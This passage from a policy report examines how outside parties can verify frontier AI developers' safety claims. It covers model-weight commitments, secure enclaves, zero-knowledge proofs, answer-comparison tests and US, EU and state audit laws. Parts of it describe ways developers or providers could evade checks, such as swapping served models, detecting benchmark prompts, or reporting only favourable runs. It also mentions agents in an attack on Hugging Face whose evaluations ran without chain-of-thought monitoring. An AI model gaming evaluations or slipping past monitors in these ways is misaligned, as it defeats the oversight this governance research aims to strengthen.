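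Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring developers to disclose facts and leaving forecasts to others. A developer that gives an outside assessor access doesn't have to say anything about catastrophe, because the assessor writes the report. The developer might challenge a duty to give access on other grounds, such as the Constitution's limits on government searches, but the compelled-speech argument would be weaker. That argument is about forcing a company to speak, and on its own it is no reason to keep outsiders from seeing the evidence.

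### What the companies support in public

In August 2026, Anthropic backed two California bills, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed them in September, on the day Governor Newsom signed them, according to CNBC. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments but that California could help set the rules in the meantime. He also told reporters that month that he had met a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act to express support for its provision on independent verifiers.

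These positions fit the companies' worries about delay quite well, since a law would slow their rivals too, and a federal law would cover more of those rivals than a state law. A less generous explanation is that a company can safely praise a federal bill that may never pass. An endorsement on the day a bill is signed also can't have done much to get it through the legislature. Anthropic's support came earlier, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted.

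But a law that sets up a register of auditors doesn't settle what those auditors may see or publish, and the two companies bargained hardest over those terms in October. Their support for verification would mean more if they also backed a legal minimum of access and a limit on redactions. OpenAI's stated principles partly address this by giving assessors control of their findings and having them disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. But the principles also require both sides to agree on scope first, so the developer can refuse a question it doesn't like.

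Other companies' positions are less clear. Google and Meta took part in the spring assessment by METR (2026) without a veto over the public report, but that doesn't commit them to supporting a law that requires such assessments. xAI has taken the clearest position against compulsory disclosure, by going to court to challenge a requirement to disclose a summary of its training data.

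## Can a claim be checked without revealing secrets?

Developers worry that outsiders will leak their models, and testers worry that a developer who sees their questions will train its next model to answer them. Cryptography, special hardware and statistics can each establish some facts while both sides keep their material private. These methods are most useful for checking whether users get the same model that testers examined.

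### Publishing a fingerprint

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and a tiny change produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can't later pass off another model as the one it hashed.

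The procedure has three steps:

1. Before testing begins, the developer hashes the weights and publishes the result with a date.
2. The testers hash the copy they received, confirm that it matches and quote the hash in their report.
3. After the release, an inspector hashes the weights on the servers that answer customers and compares the result with the published hash.

A machine that hashes two gigabytes a second would need only about six minutes for a 700-gigabyte model. Hashing is also a mature technique that software companies have long used to let customers check downloads.

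The last step is the weakest, because a published hash doesn't show which model is answering users. A developer could publish the hash of a cautious model, give testers that model and serve customers a different one, and only someone with access to the servers could catch it. Even an inspector sees only the servers the company points out, on the day of the visit. The second step can also fail, because testers who use a model over the internet don't have its weights and can't hash them.

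A commitment also covers only what the developer puts into it. Turning Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on or off would not change the hash of the model's weights. Song (2026) proposes in *FlashProve-Next* that developers commit to a model's hidden instructions, number formats and rule for choosing each word as well as its weights. If OpenAI had published a commitment to GPT-5.5's final configuration, filters included, UK AISI could have seen that its own copy was different, but the hash would not have shown whether the difference mattered.

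Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A changed hash would be a convenient trigger but a strict one, because even minor retraining changes the hash as completely as a new model does.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave loaded. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) worked out how a developer and an auditor who distrust each other could use an enclave.

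The enclave starts from software both sides can inspect. It creates an encryption key and attests to the software and the key. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts its weights with the key and sends them in, and the auditor sends in the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A second attestation, recorded in a public log, links that result to hashes of the model, code and questions.

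The design also closes the gap in commitments by tying the public service to the audited model. The developer runs that service in an enclave too, which won't operate if the weights don't match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the user's request, the model and the audit result. To give every customer this assurance, a company would have to move its entire service into enclaves.

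Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which ran without a GPU (the kind of chip that normally runs AI models). They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. By their prices, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They report a cost ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

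The compressed model also scored lower on a test of general knowledge, at 51.4% against 58.9% for the version on the GPU. The protocol lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that auditing the compressed model can then substitute for auditing the full one. That is risky when the audit is for dangerous capabilities, because compression could weaken the ability the auditor is looking for.

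#### From a rehearsal to a commercial model

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and UK AISI rehearsed the method with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side put real secrets into the enclave. The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The procedure took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The enclave used a GPU, and the paper puts the slowdown from such enclaves at under 5%, which is far more optimistic than the Cambridge prototype's figure.

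On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test that used real secrets. Two outside groups examined Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, the auditing organisation where Miles Brundage works, used prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons. Neither group could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

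This is the best evidence so far that a large developer's lawyers and security staff will accept such an arrangement. But Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model that was already on sale, so Google risked much less than it would with an unreleased flagship. A flagship may also need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of signals between them could leak information about the model. In their rehearsal, the outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which is among the things Anthropic now withholds even from METR. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined's software and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

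#### Trusting the chip

People who rely on an enclave have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. In the Google pilot, the developer of the tested model also ran the cloud, so the testers depended on the chips to hide their questions from that developer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but puts the secrets at more risk, because an attacker can steal them by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

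Reviews of such systems don't always cover the hardware. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, which relies on enclaves, but the review did not cover the underlying AMD platform.

Secrecy also makes some tests worse. An auditor who receives only an overall score can't tell whether a model failed a question or refused it. The two sides can agree to release full answers to the auditor. But an expert trying to break a safeguard changes tactics after each reply, and getting each change approved would make that work very slow. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed list of questions much better than this kind of testing.

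### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a safety test, the statement would be that the developer has weights that match its published commitment and that produced a certain score on certain questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting a chip manufacturer.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, and a proof system can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a developer multiplies the row (2, 3) by a grid with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), and claims that the answer is (17, 14). The checker picks a random number z and tests whether

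17 + 14z = 2(1 + 4z) + 3(5 + 2z)

If z is 10, both sides equal 157. A false answer of (17, 15) would make the left side 167, and the checker would reject it. A developer that knew z in advance could cheat with (27, 13), which also gives 157, but that answer would fail if z were 11, because the left side would be 170 and the right side 171. Real systems draw z from such a large range that a false answer has almost no chance of passing. They also run the check on encrypted or committed values, so the checker never sees the weights.

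Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, applied this method to parts of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. One of the model's multiplications takes about 88 million steps to do directly, which the shortcut cuts to about 4 million. Even so, proving that multiplication took nearly 57 hours on a desktop computer, because each step takes far more computation inside a proof. Checking the proof took a third of a second. Wang designed the system to cover the whole model but timed only some components.

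Other systems are much faster. The system in *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, according to *Sable* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The system in *Sable* proves models of about 30 billion parameters but does not keep their weights secret. FlashProve, which *Sable* compares with its own system, does keep them secret and has handled a much larger model, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its reported proving time is 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, so a proof of 1,024 tokens would take about 11 seconds for a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token. According to Song, FlashProve's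 proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-GPU deployment needs to read the same text.

Current proof speeds are practical for short tests but not long ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems need between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds to prove each token. Proving 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take between about three hours and five days. Proving a single run of 100 million tokens, the most that UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5, would take between 23 days and nearly three years. More machines would shorten the wait, but most of the published systems handle models far smaller than frontier models.

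#### What the proofs cover

Most systems prove the calculations of a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers, rather than the exact calculations behind the answers customers receive, because the decimals that AI chips normally use are awkward to prove. Song objects that the two versions can produce increasingly different results on long answers, so an honest company may be unable to prove what it served.

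Song's alternative leaves the running model unchanged and saves effort by proving only randomly chosen pieces of its work. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass every time. Lowering that share to 10% would raise the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds, and Song says part of the argument that the newest version keeps everything secret is unfinished.

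The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also checks samples, and takes milliseconds to commit to a model's calculations. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so it reveals a little of what the developer wants to keep secret.

Developers can reuse some of the work across several audits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, notes that a company has to commit to a model's weights only once. Its timings are sums for separate operations on synthetic data, which are weaker evidence than timings of a complete run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls industry proof systems "early-stage infrastructure", which still seems right for a frontier developer.

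### Comparing answers

Customers can sometimes detect a swapped model from its answers alone. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models were serving the versions Meta had released. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, their test compares sets of answers, about ten for each of 20 to 25 prompts. It counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position.

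Suppose that two answers from a trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and one answer from each matches at only 9. The test computes

12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6

If the models were identical, the result would be close to zero. To judge whether a result of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

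In simulations on compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It almost always distinguished unrelated models, but it detected a swap within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for less than a dollar each, and the test flagged 11 as differing from Meta's weights. If all 31 had been using Meta's weights, one or two would have failed by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They weren't necessarily fraud, because a company may compress a model to save money or configure it badly.

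The method is harder to use on closed models, because nobody outside the company has a trusted copy. Outsiders can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial sellers of access to models such as GPT-5. It found statistical differences at one seller for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but warns that passing the comparison does not certify faithful service. The comparison would also miss a swap made by the developer itself before anyone collected samples.

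Outside evaluators could get around this by saving answers from the version they tested and comparing them with the public product's answers after release. This would cost very little, but the evaluators' contracts would have to let them keep the answers, and both tests would need to use the same hidden instructions and filters.

An evasive provider is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute a cheaper model at random, or that recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the real model. If a service sent 1% of requests to a different model, only two or three of 250 sampled answers would come from it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests diverted in this way, using 16 models from ten families.

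False alarms are also a problem, since a harmless change of settings can look like a different model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a new audit method flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes to a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the same model switched between low and high reasoning effort. Detecting that switch is useful for a safety check, because a model that reasons for longer may be more dangerous.

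### Back to the biological-weapons claim

In theory, these tools can support some of the five conditions the invented developer's claim depends on, but they can't yet do so at frontier scale.

| What must be true | What the tools can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the model it released | Enclaves or proofs can tie each answer to the tested model; comparing answers can expose large differences | Which model answers requests that no enclave or proof covers |
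| Testers brought out its full ability | Nothing directly, though an enclave can make it safer for a developer to share the model | Whether better prompts or further training would have revealed more |
| The developer reported every result | A commitment to a list of planned tests can expose a missing result | Tests that were never on the list |
| The safeguards tested are the ones in use | An enclave can attest that a certain filter ran on the requests it handled | Requests that took another route, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms |
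| The developer followed its framework | A dated hash can show that a safety report existed before the release | Whether anyone read the report or overruled it |

The first row is harder to check than it looks because testers measure dangerous knowledge on a helpful-only version, whose weights, and therefore hash, differ from the product's. The developer would have to prove that both versions came from the same model through a known training process. Schnabl and colleagues think their protocol could cover further training, but their prototype covers only compression.

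Even perfect proofs would not stop a developer from choosing which results to publish. In the earlier example of five test runs, the company could publish valid proofs of the four low scores and omit the fifth, 61%. If it had committed to all five runs in advance, readers would notice the missing result, but the company could still have tried the runs privately before deciding which ones to commit to. Ruling that out would require a record of all the company's computing, much as finding undeclared training runs would.

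A cryptographic proof can confirm a test score without showing that the test is a good one. If the developer used multiple-choice questions to decide whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, cryptography could show that the model scored 22% on them. Biologists would still have to judge whether a novice using the model could do the laboratory work.

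## Which laws require outside audits or access to unreleased models?

Experts can judge a developer's tests only if they can see them, and few laws give outsiders that right. As of early December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to admit an outside auditor, although an enacted Illinois law will do so from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) has been able to demand a developer's documents and test its models. The other measures are bills, promises or rules for auditors.

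| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | What outsiders examine | Unreleased models | Who sees the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents, information and the model itself | Doubtful if the company doesn't plan to market the model | The Commission and experts it appoints | Powers usable since 2 August 2026 |
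| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the act's main section, including the developer's own framework | Yes, where the framework covers internal use | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | Act: 1 January 2027; audits: 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Assessors; no developer has to hire one | Internal controls, if a company orders an audit | No specific rule | The audited company | Criteria for assessors by January 2028; register by January 2029 |
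| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Heaviest duties for the largest developers | Open while a sponsor rewrites the bill | A reported redraft would cover AI that helps build AI | Open | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Severe risks from a model | Yes, before release | The Commission's AI Office; the public in summary, where necessary | Published July 2025 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | Yes, during training | A committee of the company's board | Signed 29 September 2026; no deadline |
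| US pre-release review | Voluntary | Developers that opt in | Advanced models | Yes, in a 30-day window | The federal government | Framework finished by 1 August 2026 |
| Testing by CAISSI and UK AISI | Voluntary | Developers that agree | Capabilities and safeguards | Yes, by agreement | The developer; the public often through a system card | Set by each agreement |

### Illinois: compliance or safety?

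Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the laws of California and New York. The law's main addition is an annual audit. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section in question, Section 10, requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and send the state summaries of the risks of internal use. Newspapers described the audit duty in terms that the statute doesn't use, as in the Washington Examiner's headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Levi, Ridgway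 and colleagues (2026) wrote more accurately in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance.

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra filters for any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological knowledge. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and switched on the filters. A safety auditor would also ask whether the test measures anything dangerous and whether 50% is too high. Under the Illinois act, a developer that follows a lax framework can get a clean report. The developer can also rewrite the framework on the same terms as in California, so an auditor would probably not have faulted Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause.

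The audit does cover some safety questions, though. Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section must consider whether the developer's safety claims were true, or at least reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The act also requires any federal law that replaces it to include audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests that legislators expected auditors to look at the risk assessments as well as the paperwork. A developer could still argue for the narrower reading, and the question will remain unsettled until an auditor and a developer disagree about it.

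The audit includes unreleased models because the framework must cover the risks of internal use and the decision to use a model "extensively internally". An auditor could therefore check whether a company followed its own rules for an unreleased model. The audit does not directly cover the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

#### What the auditor can see

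The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The auditor can therefore compare the redacted documents with the originals, a task the California and New York laws assign to nobody. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict the auditor's notes and copies.

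The act does not mention access to the model, a version without refusals, or staff. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary, but a cautious one might settle for documents. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The same legal duty could therefore lead to a thorough investigation at one company and a document review at another.

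Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets and public safety. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, even though it doesn't require developers to provide them.

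In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will examine frameworks that have only just become binding there. Most large developers will already have one under California's law. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. Developers also don't have to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

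### California: rules for the assessors

California's two new laws regulate the people who check AI companies. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire one or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

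The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. An early version would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over harm from a certified model. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The change gives developers less reason to look for a lenient assessor, but also less reason to commission an audit.

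Legislators also changed what counts as an audit. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether an AI system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. In the final version, an audit covers the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law, a definition close to the one Illinois chose. Verification organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found at any particular company.

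AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the audited company a signed report, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. The deadline is a year after the Illinois audits begin. An auditor who checks one framework against both states' laws would probably have to register from 2029.

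Virginia's legislature has told a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The independent testing that Governor Newsom recommended in November would cover models long before their release. But he leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to make his recommendations law.

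### The European Union: power to look inside

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

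Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents a developer must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and can demand access to the model through an API or deeper technical means, including source code.

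These powers give the Commission access without the developer's consent, which neither American auditors nor METR has. But the Commission never has to evaluate a model, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year even if nothing seems wrong. The act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and doesn't require it to publish its evaluations, so the public may learn little from them.

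The Commission's powers are weakest for models used only inside a company. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk conditions, which can happen during training, but this requirement helps only if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, for instance, ran on an internal OpenAI model. If OpenAI had no plans to market that model, the Commission would probably have struggled to demand access to it.

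#### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their systemic-risk models, but doesn't require outside evaluators. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing.

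One of the code's two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, which broadly means that its abilities, safeguards and likely uses give no reason to expect greater risk. This avoids full evaluations of minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but that scarcity could lead many developers to use it. A developer might also deter qualified evaluators by offering them little time or strictly limiting what they can publish, and then use the exception. The code provides some protection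 against abuse, because a signatory that used no external evaluators must justify this in its report to the AI Office.

Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The similarly-safe exception also applies here. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the act but may show that it does in another way.

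### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would use federal law to bring independent verifiers into the largest American developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the bill.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, which implies that the original would have overridden at least some stricter laws, perhaps including the Illinois audit requirement. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Because that work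 happens inside a company, auditors would have to examine internal deployment rather than wait for a release.

The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive to it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to help write bills.

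Even so, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which they are far from having. State legislatures may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November. If Congress passes an audit law, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own rules, but only if the federal audits were at least roughly as strict.

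### The White House Accord

Trump prefers what he calls corporate "self-policing". On 29 September 2026, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek did not sign.

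Each company promised four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

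As written, the accord covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's act does, because the controls must operate during training. Checking whether those controls work as "intended" is also useful, because an assessor who tested monitoring on every internal route might have found that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. However, the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an assessor could approve weak controls that work as designed.

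The accord omits almost everything needed to check whether companies keep their promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. It also sets no minimum level of access, no deadline and no duty to publish, so a company could hire a consultant for a week, give the report to its board and fairly claim to have kept its word. No agency oversees the accord, and there is no penalty for breaking it. It may be most useful inside the companies, since directors who receive a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

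The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring notes that the Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by the beginning of February 2027.

### Tests by governments

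The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), already get access to some models before release. They have more access than the public, but no legal right to it, and must negotiate it with each developer. When OpenAI gave UK AISI a wrongly configured copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, the institute had no power to demand the right one or delay the launch.

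A presidential order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", added a more formal but still voluntary route (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review an advanced model. Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, and the final order cut the window to 30 days (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

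Thirty days contain about 21 working days, and the EU's code treats 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough for a serious test if the government receives the right model on the first day and nothing goes wrong. Ninety days would also have left time to check that the developer had fixed the problems found in testing.

Outsiders could not tell what a review would involve. Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it planned to release the document, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at a private meeting (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Semafor pointed out that companies that were not invited might have to decide whether to join a scheme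 without seeing its terms.

The British institute also depends on the US government, because most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. The US government blocked the institute's early access to models until October 2026. A British law compelling access would not fully remove this dependence, since Britain might order an American developer to share a model while the US ordered it not to.

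## Who should choose and pay the auditors?

When compulsory audits begin in Illinois in 2028, each developer will hire its own auditor, as companies do in most industries. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient with the client. Economists measured the damage this does and tested an alternative at polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

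In 1996 Gujarat began to require a yearly audit of its more polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of a proper set of readings, so some auditors probably never took the readings. Board officials thought the reports too unreliable to act on. Industry lost a court case to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them.

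Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that private firms had to audit. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
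- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

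Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

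Higher fees alone probably don't explain the auditors' honesty. The researchers estimate that an auditor who had previously taken no readings would have spent an extra 26,000 rupees to do the job properly, while average pay rose by only 21,000. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because all the treated plants got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more work without random assignment.

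### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system already had safeguards like those California is now building for AI auditors, such as official criteria, but certified auditors still filed false reports. The same auditors reported much more truthfully when their clients could no longer choose them and somebody checked their work. This suggests that licensing is a poor substitute for changing who hires the auditor.

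Repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. An engineering college could go back to the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the two readings. Nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so two honest teams could reach different answers. A bonus for agreement might then reward auditors for using the same bad test. Repeat checks would work better on questions with definite answers, such as which version of a model the auditor examined, or whether a filter was running on a given day.

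Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, from a 2012 paper by Rahman, that doesn't need an agreed measure. Whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For example, a regulator could arrange for a developer to switch off monitoring on a few harmless test runs and see whether the auditor reported it. This would expose an auditor who wasn't checking or who kept quiet about problems, but it couldn't show whether the auditor would find a kind of flaw the regulator hadn't thought of.

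Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. AI evaluators specialise, so if only two teams understood biological weapons, picking one of them at random would offer little protection.

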